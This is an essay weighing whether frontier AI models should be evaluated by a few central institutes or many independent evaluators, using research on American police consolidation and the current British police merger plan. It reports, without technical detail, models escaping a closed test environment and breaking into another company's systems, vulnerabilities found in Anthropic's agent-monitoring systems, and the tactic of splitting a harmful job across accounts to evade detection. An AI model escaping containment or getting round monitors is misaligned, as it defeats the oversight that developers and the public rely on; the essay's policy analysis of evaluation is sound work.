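# Should frontier AI models be evaluated by a few central institutes or many independent evaluators? The evidence from police and utility consolidation

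## Who evaluates frontier models, and what the argument over city services was about

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer tests it before release but has a financial stake in the result, so customers, governments and the public have reason to want an outside check too. An evaluator is any organisation outside the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. Some evaluators are government bodies, usually called safety institutes, and others are non-profits or companies.

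Governments now have to decide how to arrange this work. They could build one strong evaluator with the staff, computing power and legal authority to examine every important model closely. Or they could rely on several evaluators whose work overlaps, in the hope that one catches what another misses. American reformers and their critics argued over a similar choice for police forces and utilities through much of the twentieth century, and researchers later measured how large and small providers performed. AI evaluation is only a few years old and has no such record.

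### Four kinds of evaluation

A capability test measures what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and scoring the results. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) unveiled a testing platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data matters because a model trained on the test questions will score better than it should. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator failed to draw out what it can do. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in their survey and proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the harm the system could cause.

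Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail to find flaws. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability, cites a 2023 exercise with thousands of participants at the hacker convention DEF CON. Red-teamers don't need a fixed list of questions, and their findings depend heavily on their skill and the time they have.

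A safeguard test checks whether a particular defence holds. For example, a developer may have trained its model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon. The tester tries to get the help anyway, often with a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get past the refusal. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs all specialise in this work. They use red-teaming to do it, so the two activities overlap, but a safeguard test targets a specific defence and can reach a verdict on it. Brundage and colleagues note that most testers attack one system at a time, and few check whether a company would notice somebody splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spreading them over several accounts. Academic researchers showed that this could work, and people later misused models this way.

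An audit of company practices examines the people and systems around a model rather than the model itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two visits to AI companies. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

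Auditors can also work only from published documents, which is cheaper but reveals less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's written safety policy 10 per cent for outside vetting of its test protocols, because the policy mentioned external experts but set up no regular arrangement for using them.

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" only for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, meant to give assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, they also require deep and secure access to information that the company does not publish. By that definition, frontier AI auditing barely existed when they wrote in January 2026, and much of what companies and journalists now call auditing would not qualify.

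Evaluators get different levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, they can send the model inputs and study the outputs, as any customer can. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the written reasoning it produces before it answers. "White-box" access lets evaluators examine the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Evaluators have to negotiate separately for training records, source code and staff interviews, which none of these levels includes.

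The choice between one evaluator and many depends partly on what access evaluators get. A hundred teams can test a public product with little effort from its developer, but having that many inside the developer's offices would be a serious security problem. Each team would also take up staff time.

### Who does the work in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, is the largest specialised evaluator for which Brundage and colleagues give figures. It and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The UK institute publishes more about its methods and results than other government evaluators do, though still a limited amount.

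The American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has changed its name again. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISSI is a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and that it had no permanent leader in early November. The American institute is much smaller than the British one even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

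The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, whereas the British and American institutes have mostly depended on developers' cooperation.

In 2024 nine countries and the European Commission formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which in December 2025 became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the Commission. The network has no authority over its members, who use it to coordinate and run joint exercises. One of these was a test of AI agents in July 2025, and Brundage and colleagues list every member except the United States as a participant.

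The private evaluators are small and mostly specialised. METR had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research, which focuses on whether models deceive, had 15 to 20. Transluce emphasises white-box work, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Gray Swan tests how well safeguards resist attack. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom.

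Private evaluators have since gained more access inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements for embedded work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that "only a few hundred full-time employees" work on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI, in a handful of non-profits and government-backed institutes. They used public information about the main organisations and call their figures approximate. The order of magnitude looks right, since the British institute, METR and Apollo Research together employ roughly 140 to 170 people on the numbers above. However, the estimate is almost a year old and leaves out the much larger conventional computer security industry, whose firms already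 test AI companies' networks.

The field is already lopsided, since the British institute alone has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research combined. For now, the supply of people also limits every plan. A government that wanted one large central institute would have to hire from the same few hundred people as a government that wanted twenty competing auditors. In 2024, NTIA warned that demand for people who are both qualified and fully independent could exceed supply. Anthropic had told NTIA that the talent was concentrated in private AI laboratories, which is a problem because evaluators are supposed to be independent of those laboratories.

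### The rules that create demand for evaluators

Until recently developers invited outside evaluators in when they chose to. Three sets of rules are changing that, each in its own way.

The European rules are the strongest. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which makes it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. This duty depends on signatories being able to find qualified evaluators. At the start of 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not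 signed.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. When Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Illinois and New York were both considering bills that included annual third-party audits. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026 as part of SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described that month as the first law of its kind in any state. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. The law's main requirement is that the developer publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The law thus creates steady work for auditors of company practices but much less for people who test models, because a developer could pass the audit by following its own framework, even if it had promised little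 in it.

The White House Accord is the most pressing of the three and the least binding. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it at the end of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

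The US government also has a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, in which CAISSI plays a part. Its terms are hard to assess. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In November, the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

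Together, these rules require more evaluation than evaluators can easily supply. Brundage and colleagues thought that third parties could probably cover the whole industry at a basic level of assurance, but could not immediately meet demand if every company needed the most thorough kind of audit. Accounting firms, law firms and security companies may fill some of the gap, alone or with specialists as subcontractors, but it is unclear whether they will do it well.

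### The quarrel over "too many governments"

An American metropolitan area in the 1960s typically had a large city at its centre and dozens of suburbs around it, many with their own police force. Counties, school districts and water districts overlapped with these municipalities. A generation of reformers saw this as plain waste. The Committee for Economic Development, an association of business leaders, made an especially drastic proposal in *Modernizing Local Government* (1966). It counted about 80,000 local governments in the United States and recommended cutting the number by at least 80 per cent.

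The reformers favoured consolidation, the merging of several providers into one or a few, for several reasons. A force of ten officers could not afford a detective bureau or a crime laboratory. Neighbouring towns each bought the same equipment and left it idle much of the time. Criminals crossed town boundaries more easily than police did, and a resident with a complaint might not know which of several governments to blame. Consolidation seemed to solve all these problems. It would bring economies of scale, meaning that each unit of service would cost less as one provider produced more, and make clear who was in charge.

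Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had already published a reply in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They argued that having many governments in a metropolitan area was not in itself evidence of a problem. The right size for a provider depends on the service, so a neighbourhood patrol and a regional water system need not share the same boundaries. Separate governments could compete, sign contracts with one another and settle their disputes, so a system that looked disorderly might still be working.

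For some years the two sides argued mainly from principle. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, thought the reformers' claims could be tested. Her 1972 article *Metropolitan Reform* restated them as propositions about what would happen if governments became larger, fewer and more hierarchical. She and her students had begun testing the claims in 1970 by studying police forces around Indianapolis, and their first results did not favour the large department.

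The vocabulary that came out of this quarrel is worth having, because it separates things that the phrase "too many governments" runs together.

Provision means deciding what service is wanted and paying for it, while production means doing the work. For example, Lakewood, a Californian suburb that became a city in 1954, bought its policing from Los Angeles County, so Lakewood provided the service and the county sheriff's deputies produced it. In this way, dozens of small governments can share one large producer, and one large government can buy from dozens of small producers. Similarly, a state can require and fund the evaluation of AI models without employing any testers.

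Direct services, such as patrol, go to citizens. Auxiliary services, such as crime laboratories, training academies and radio dispatch, go to police forces. The distinction matters because a small force may patrol well while relying on somebody else's laboratory. In AI evaluation, a secure computing facility or a bank of unpublished test questions would count as auxiliary if several evaluators used it.

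Fragmentation is the division of a service among many separate providers. Reformers used the word as a criticism, but it can also be a neutral description. Overlap means that two or more providers do the same kind of work for the same people or on the same object. A region can have either without much of the other. Twenty suburbs that each police only their own streets are fragmented but hardly overlap, while a city police force and a county sheriff who patrol the same road overlap even though there are only two of them. AI evaluation is fragmented when SecureBio examines a model's knowledge of biology and Apollo Research examines its tendency to deceive, and it overlaps when the British and American institutes both test the same model for the same danger. The argument that a second evaluator will catch the first one's mistakes is an argument for overlap, and having many specialists who each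 test for something different doesn't support it.

A polycentric system has several decision-making centres that act independently under common rules and adjust to one another. A group of twenty police forces that never communicate with each other does not meet the last condition, so it is fragmented rather than polycentric.

Frontier AI evaluation only partly meets the definition. It has several independent centres, and the AI Evaluator Forum and the intergovernmental network are attempts at adjustment, but it mostly lacks common rules. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators use different scoring methods and different assumptions about who might do harm and how, which makes it difficult or even meaningless to compare their results. They also found that nearly every evaluation takes place under a confidential contract that the evaluator and developer negotiate case by case.

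### How many evaluators, and who chooses them

Those contracts raise the question of who selects and pays evaluators. This is separate from how many evaluators there should be, though people often combine the two questions. The developer, a government, an insurer or an industry fund could select and pay them, and each could use one evaluator or thirty.

Some of these combinations already exist. Taxpayers fund the British institute, and no developer can replace it with a more agreeable one. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Illinois requires an audit by law but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, so the state has taken over only one half of provision, the decision that the work must happen. Brundage and colleagues list other options, including a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry, but recommend none of them yet because there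 is little evidence on how well they work. Either the fund or the levy could support many competing evaluators without letting developers choose among them.

Confusing the two questions leads to bad arguments on both sides. People who distrust auditors picked by the developer may conclude that there should be one public institute, although the problem is that the developer picks them. Someone who fears that an institute will be weak or open to political pressure may conclude that developers should hire their own auditors, but that fear is a reason to have more than one evaluator, whoever pays.

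The police studies are evidence on the first question only. Residents of American suburbs paid for their police through taxes and wanted good policing, and suspects could not choose which department investigated them.

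## The case for a few strong evaluators

The American case for fewer and larger police forces came mainly from national commissions. The President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice reported in 1967, and the National Advisory Commission on Criminal Justice Standards and Goals in 1973. The Committee for Economic Development, which had already called for abolishing most local governments, proposed a complete administrative overhaul of the criminal justice system, including the police, in *Reducing Crime and Assuring Justice* (1972).

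Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker (1976), in *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery*, listed the reforms that these bodies and a federal advisory commission wanted. The proposals would have cut the number of police agencies in metropolitan areas by as much as 90 per cent and set a minimum size for the rest of between 10 and 50 full-time officers. Even the lowest minimum was drastic, since about half the forces that Ostrom and her colleagues counted in 80 metropolitan areas had fewer than ten.

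### What the police reformers expected from size

The National Sheriffs' Association's *An Evaluation Study in the Area of Contract Law Enforcement*, a literature review from the 1970s, has the fullest collection of the reformers' arguments. Sheriffs sold policing to small towns, so the association had a stake in the subject. Its review is openly sceptical in places, but it quotes the reformers at length. They believed that the country was losing to crime, and pointed out that police had solved 25 per cent of known offences in 1960 but only 20 per cent in 1969. They blamed forces that were "too many and too small". The Chicago area alone had six sheriffs' offices and 201 municipal police departments, 93 of them in communities with fewer than 5,000 residents.

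The reformers' argument about cost applied economies of scale, an idea from manufacturing, to police headquarters, purchasing and specialist staff. Training was also a problem for small forces, because when they sent an officer to the academy, they had nobody to cover the shift. The President's Commission therefore wanted states to keep reserves of officers whom local forces could borrow.

The Commission's researchers also found police units working at cross purposes on the same crimes. When police chiefs spoke of close cooperation, they often meant only that their forces were not in conflict. Service was also unequal. Some towns could not afford even basic patrols, and residents' protection depended on which side of a boundary they lived on. Finally, the reformers wanted someone to be clearly responsible. When many officials shared a decision, they could delay it or cancel out each other's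 work, and party bosses could control the result without voters noticing.

The Commission was more cautious than the 90 per cent figure suggests. It wanted to keep as much local control as was reasonable, and thought crime laboratories, records, radio and jails were the best services to share. It regarded work with young offenders as the most local job. In its view, a single metropolitan government offered the best chance of unifying the police completely, but contracts between existing governments were much easier to arrange.

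Ostrom and colleagues charged that none of the major recommendations cited empirical evidence. The reformers had mostly counted agencies, which doesn't show how well each agency works or what arrangements the agencies have with each other. The Commission's methods support this charge. Its researchers read the literature, visited about a dozen places, interviewed officials and held two conferences. They did not compare the service that residents of large and small jurisdictions received, and they began their discussion of merging whole departments by assuming that there had to be fewer departments.

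Some reformers also made the claim about cost in a way that was hard to test. When costs rose after a merger, they replied that the benefit had come as extra services instead. That may have been true in particular cases, but checking it would have required measuring the services.

Ostrom's charge does not show that the reformers were wrong. Nobody needs a survey to know that a force of ten officers cannot run its own crime laboratory. But the reformers had little evidence on whether such a force should also give up its patrols.

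### The British plan to merge 43 forces

The same argument is going on now in England and Wales, which have 43 local police forces. The government published its plan in January 2026 in the Home Office's *From local to national* (2026), a White Paper promising far fewer forces by the end of the next parliament. The Home Office gave five reasons:

- Each force pays for its own headquarters, management and support staff, and some of the smaller ones are struggling financially.
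- Specialists in areas such as firearms, cybercrime and major crime would learn more from each other, and cover more ground, if they worked in fewer centres.
- Victims get very different service depending on where they live.
- Smaller forces routinely struggle with major incidents and have to borrow officers from others.
- National decisions need the agreement of 86 people, because each force has a chief constable and an elected commissioner.

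The Home Office's five reasons are close to those on the American list and have the same weakness. It wrote that "the evidence suggests" specialist centres work better, but cited no study for that or for the other four.

British forces are much larger, though. Outside London, they range from just over 1,000 officers to more than 8,000, so the smallest is about twenty times the highest minimum size that the American reformers proposed. The reformers' arguments about ten-officer departments do not by themselves justify merging two forces of 1,000.

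The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of London's Metropolitan Police, to recommend how many police forces there should be. In mid-November, Shaw (2026) reported in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* that Hogan-Howe had submitted his findings but the Home Office had not published them. Shaw understood that they recommended fewer than a dozen forces. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought there might be as few as 12 and warned that taking power away from local areas could undermine the government's aims.

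Several of the most senior police officers support the mergers. Sir Andy Cooke, who ran the police inspectorate until March, told MPs that reform would "save a fortune", while the chief of Greater Manchester Police put the initial cost at a couple of billion pounds. But 29 elected commissioners and two deputy mayors wrote to the prime minister that there was no evidence, "academic or otherwise", that larger forces perform better, and that forces already share a good deal of work through regional and national collaborations. The commissioners have an interest in the outcome because the White Paper would abolish their posts. Still, Ostrom made the same criticism fifty years ago, and the Home Office doesn't answer it in its five reasons.

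On 18 November, Mahmood shifted the emphasis by announcing about 200 Local Police Commands, each covering a town or rural area, with specialist services above them and a National Police Service at the top. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) still does not give the number of regional forces. Nation.Cymru's *Future of Wales’s four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* (2026) reports that the future boundaries of the four Welsh forces are also undecided.

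### The matching case for safety institutes

Unlike police reformers in England and Wales, who would have to merge 43 forces, a government that wants one large AI evaluation institute can build it without paying for a merger or taking away anybody's local force. The existing evaluators are also small enough for the American reformers' calculations about small police departments to apply. Apollo Research, with 15 to 20 staff, is much closer in size to a ten-officer department than to any force in England and Wales.

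The Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* describes present efforts as "fragmented and incomplete" and recommends that governments support and promote safety institutes in assessing frontier systems. It also recommends better access for other outside evaluators, so it argues for strong institutes without claiming that they should do all the work. Five main points support that further claim.

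The first reason is that specialists are scarce. Testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus takes a virologist, engineers who can get the best performance out of the model, and people who can keep the results secure. One institute can employ all of them and move the team from model to model, while ten small evaluators would have to compete for the same few virologists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators who lack a skill could subcontract or form consortia, much as a small police force uses the state's crime laboratory. They also warn against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

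Governments also have knowledge that they will not share with most private auditors. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. An evaluator cannot judge a model's answer about such a design without knowing the correct one. A government institute can hire people with security clearances and put them in touch with the weapons laboratories. I see no easy way for many independent testers to match this, but it matters for only a few subjects, and testing whether a model flatters its users or writes faulty code does not require a clearance.

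The third attraction is comparable results. Evaluators now use different methods, so their results can't be compared. An institute that ran the same test on every model under the same conditions would fix this, much as police reformers hoped that one force would give every neighbourhood the same service. Several evaluators could also produce comparable results by agreeing on a common test, but so far they mostly haven't, which is the practical argument for giving the job to one body.

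A legislature is more likely to give the power to demand documents and fine companies to a public body than to twenty private firms, because ministers and courts can hold a public body to account. Being the central body is not enough to secure these powers, since the British and American institutes mostly lack them. If a public institute did have them, citizens would also know whom to blame when a dangerous model got through, although a government that captured the institute would control the whole system.

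Developers would like a single point of contact. The US Commerce Department offered them one in June 2025, when it said that its renamed institute would be industry's main contact in government for testing. If ten evaluators each negotiated access with six developers, they would need 60 agreements, while one institute would need six. The Home Office raised a similar problem when it complained about 86 decision-makers. What is convenient for developers may not be good for the public, but a single contact could give engineers more time to fix their systems, since they wouldn't have to spend a week explaining them to a tenth evaluator.

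### The security argument

Each additional evaluator with deep access is also another place where something dangerous could leak. The most valuable target is the model's weights. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

An evaluator's findings can be dangerous too. A record of a reliable jailbreak, or of the prompts that drew out useful advice on making a pathogen, is also a set of instructions for misuse. METR found vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring systems, and until Anthropic fixed them, a list of them would have helped anyone trying to get past the monitoring.

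The risk of a serious leak grows with the number of evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of evaluators, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is 2 per cent with one evaluator, about 10 per cent with five and about 33 per cent with twenty.

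The harm from leaks depends on how many models each leak exposes as well as on how many leaks there are. If five developers have one model each, a single institute with access to all five might have a 2 per cent chance each year of leaking them all, for an average of 0.1 models leaked a year. If five evaluators each work inside a different developer, a leak is about five times as likely but exposes only one model, so the average is still 0.1. If all five evaluators have access to all five models, the average rises to about 0.5.

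So the security argument counts mainly against having several evaluators examine the same developer, and much less against dividing the developers among different evaluators. This weakens the case for using a second evaluator to catch the first one's mistakes.

In reality, the chance of a leak would differ between evaluators. A government institute could call on its country's intelligence services for protection, which a small non-profit might find difficult. But spies would try harder to get into an institute that held every company's secrets. The developers are a risk as well, since they keep the weights on their own servers and have far more employees than any evaluator. If a developer is already easy to steal from, adding another careful evaluator increases the danger only a little.

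### Tiered access, vetting and testing on site

People who want more evaluators reply that companies can grant deep access carefully, for example by giving each evaluator only the access its job requires. A team that tests the public product doesn't need the weights. Brundage and colleagues would base access on the audit's scope and on which of four levels of confidence it is meant to provide. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception only at the highest.

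The first level matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, but consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Tiered access therefore protects the weights but leaves most evaluators unable to be sure that the company is being honest with them. It also does little to protect findings, because a tester with only a customer's access can still discover a dangerous jailbreak.

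A government or an accrediting body could vet evaluators by checking their staff and security before allowing them to evaluate models. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades of certificate, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States.

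Careful vetting would make it harder for a thief to get a job with an evaluator, but it wouldn't stop a capable foreign intelligence service from hacking an honest evaluator. It would also take time and shrink an already small workforce, especially if the rules excluded foreign nationals. An accrediting body would have to do the vetting, and a body with the power to exclude evaluators is a central institution, so anyone who proposes vetting accepts part of the case for centralisation.

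Under the third arrangement, evaluators must work on the developer's premises, so the weights never leave. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to only part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could summarise or analyse whatever is too sensitive to share directly.

Testing on the developer's premises probably does the most to protect the weights, but evaluators still leave knowing what they found. A confidentiality agreement that stops them from leaking a vulnerability may also stop them from warning the public about it. The developer owns the computers, so it may be able to see the test questions and train its next model on them. Working on site doesn't guarantee useful access either, as METR and Redwood Research discovered at OpenAI. If an AI system summarises the sensitive material, the evaluators have to trust the summary and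 may have no way to check what it left out.

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers, product-testing laboratories and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. This is good evidence that many outside firms can keep a client's secrets under controlled terms, but I find it less reassuring about model weights. When an accountant leaks a company's figures, the company suffers most of the damage, so it has a strong reason to insist on strict terms. Stolen weights could harm people who had no part in the contract. A developer and an evaluator might therefore agree on security that is good enough for them but too weak for everyone else. A government would have reason to set minimum terms even if it allowed many evaluators.

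## The case for many evaluators, and for dividing the work by task

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren wrote mainly to stop reformers from condemning a system that few people had studied. The reformers complained of "too many governments and not enough government". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren replied that what looked like disorder might be an order nobody had yet described. They said much less about common rules than Ostrom did later, when he concluded that independent governments need such rules to work well side by side.

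### Towns as firms in an industry

They compared the governments of a metropolitan area to the firms in an industry. Carmakers compete with one another, but they have also pooled their patents, and few people would call car manufacturing chaotic. Whether the towns in a given area competed and cooperated in this way was an empirical question.

The 1961 essay, which Vincent Ostrom (1991) reprinted in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, gives large bodies plenty to do, though readers have often taken its argument for a defence of small government. Pasadena could not control its own smog, because the dirty air covered much of southern California. A machine for painting lines on roads might pay for itself only if several small cities shared it. But it makes little sense for the voters of a city of three million to plan one neighbourhood playground. A single organisation that provides every service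 will therefore be the wrong size for most of them. According to the essay, a giant government would also be slow, and residents might wait two or three years for a new pavement even when they were paying for it themselves.

Their best example of competition was Los Angeles County, which sold policing to Lakewood and other small cities by the unit. Each unit was a patrol car on continuous duty, with supporting services, at a fixed price. A city that disliked the price or the service could set up its own force, and for jobs such as street sweeping it could also hire a private contractor or a neighbouring city. They thought this kind of competition needed several producers close together and public information about each one's performance. AI evaluation has the producers, but confidential contracts keep much of the information from the public.

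The reformers had also assumed that duplication was waste. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, replied that it isn't necessarily waste when agencies offer similar but distinct services to different groups. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of local police. His argument is a good defence of AI evaluators with different specialities, but a weaker defence of two evaluators who run the same test on the same model.

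### When a polycentric system works badly

Ostrom took his definition of a polycentric order from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In such an order, independent bodies adjust to one another under common rules. Ostrom admitted that he and his co-authors had seriously neglected those rules in 1961.

He also said he had never claimed that all such systems are efficient. He gave three conditions for efficiency: the governments must match the scale of the services they provide, cooperate where doing so benefits them all, and have a way to settle conflicts.

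AI evaluation falls furthest short in settling conflicts. If two evaluators reach opposite verdicts on a model, no court or agency has the job of deciding between them. Southern California's water suppliers, who pumped from the same underground basins, could at least sue each other, and the state courts' decisions became much of the region's water policy.

Ostrom was just as clear that an ordinary market would fail to supply public services. People benefit from clean air or a safe street whether or not they pay, so a community has to arrange collective payment before competition among producers can help. The same is true of much AI testing. Everyone is safer if a tester finds that a model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but few people would buy that test for themselves. Ostrom's case for many evaluators therefore also requires a government, a levy or some other way to pay for tests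 collectively.

Independent bodies can also lose their independence without merging. Ostrom's example was the American political boss of the late nineteenth century, who left public offices formally separate but controlled the people in them. Twenty AI evaluators that all depended on the same two or three developers for income would be in a similar position.

According to the 1961 paper, local officials who feared that a higher authority would step in tended to negotiate in secret and suppress information about their differences. AI evaluators who fear losing access to a developer have a comparable reason to keep quiet.

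### Elinor Ostrom's six assumptions

Much later, Elinor Ostrom (2010), in *Organizational economics*, a comment on an article by the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, set out the assumptions behind the case for many providers. In plain terms, they are:

1. Public services differ a great deal in how people produce them and in how many people they affect.
2. People in one neighbourhood want more similar services than people across a whole metropolitan area do.
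3. Where there are several jurisdictions, residents learn how well their own is doing by seeing how the others handle similar problems.
4. A large number of possible producers gives elected officials a more effective choice.
5. Jurisdictions of different sizes and kinds give citizens and officials more ways to find the best available service.
6. Producers who must compete for contracts look harder for new methods, work closer to the most efficient size and get more cooperation from the people they serve.

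Researchers can test most of these. To check whether services differ, they can collect the costs of each service at different sizes. A survey will show whether neighbours want similar things. Researchers can measure the effect of competition by comparing producers before and after they have to bid for their contracts.

The assumption about learning from neighbouring jurisdictions did badly when it was tested. McGinnis (2014), in *Reflections on Fifty Papers from the Ostrom Workshop*, describes how Lyons and Lowery compared Louisville, which had many local governments, with Lexington, which had merged its own. Louisville's residents were not very well informed about the services they received, and satisfaction did not differ consistently between the two areas. But the study looked at ordinary residents, and officials who buy services for a living may compare them more carefully.

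The two assumptions about choice are the hardest to test. More producers mean more options almost by definition, so only the "effective" and "best available" parts need testing. For that, researchers need a good independent measure of quality, which is hard to find for policing and harder still for AI evaluation.

The assumption that services differ carries over to AI most easily, because testing a model's knowledge of viruses takes different people and equipment from testing whether it flatters its users. The assumption about neighbourhoods carries over least well, because people everywhere have much the same interest in avoiding an engineered pandemic. It applies better to everyday uses, where a hospital and a bank may want different things from a model. Competition helps only if the buyer wants a strict test, and a developer choosing its own auditor may not want one.

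### Opening AI testing to more people

In March 2024, more than 350 people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) gave the full argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies' terms of service forbid users from trying to get harmful material out of a model, which is what red-teamers have to do, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but the company decides who takes part.

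Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting what they find. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue them. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts. A criminal could pose as a researcher, so a university or another trusted body could vouch for testers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal to anyone it had suspended. The company could still act against people who misused its model.

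This would cost developers little and would not give anyone new access to a model's weights. But the testers usually can't start until the model is on sale, so a developer could keep both promises and still release a model that nobody outside the company has checked.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also recommended a safe harbour in their 2025 report on AI policy for California. They wanted outside evaluators partly because thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company employs or hires for the purpose, and because these people don't answer to the company.

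Most of the thousands of people in this argument are part-time testers, not the few hundred who evaluate frontier models full time. Large numbers of them are good for finding strange prompts that get past a safeguard, because each tester brings different languages, habits and ideas. They are much less useful for a study that needs a virologist, a laboratory and three months. The argument from scale is therefore strong for red-teaming public products but weak for testing the risks that worry governments most.

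A system with many testers also needs a way to share what they learn. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company to receive the reports, and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. These proposals come closer to Vincent Ostrom's idea than simply adding testers does, since they would give independent people common rules and a way to adjust to one another.

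None of these testers could keep a dangerous model off the market. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask, warn or publish, "but cannot stop anything". The European Commission is now an exception because it can restrict a model's access to the European market. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, and adding more evaluators would not provide one.

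Rosenbacke and colleagues also offer some encouragement to people who don't want to wait for a central authority. They looked at fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices move too fast, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. But they chose safeguards that people still know about, and rules that one party adopted and everyone else ignored would be much harder to find.

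### Large bodies for some tasks and small ones for others

Elinor Ostrom and Roger Parks favored neither a single large police agency nor only small ones in their paper *Neither Gargantua nor the Land of Lilliputs*, written in 1987 and published in 1999. According to McGinnis, they used data on police forces in 80 metropolitan areas and concluded that the most efficient areas had large agencies for some services and smaller departments for immediate response.

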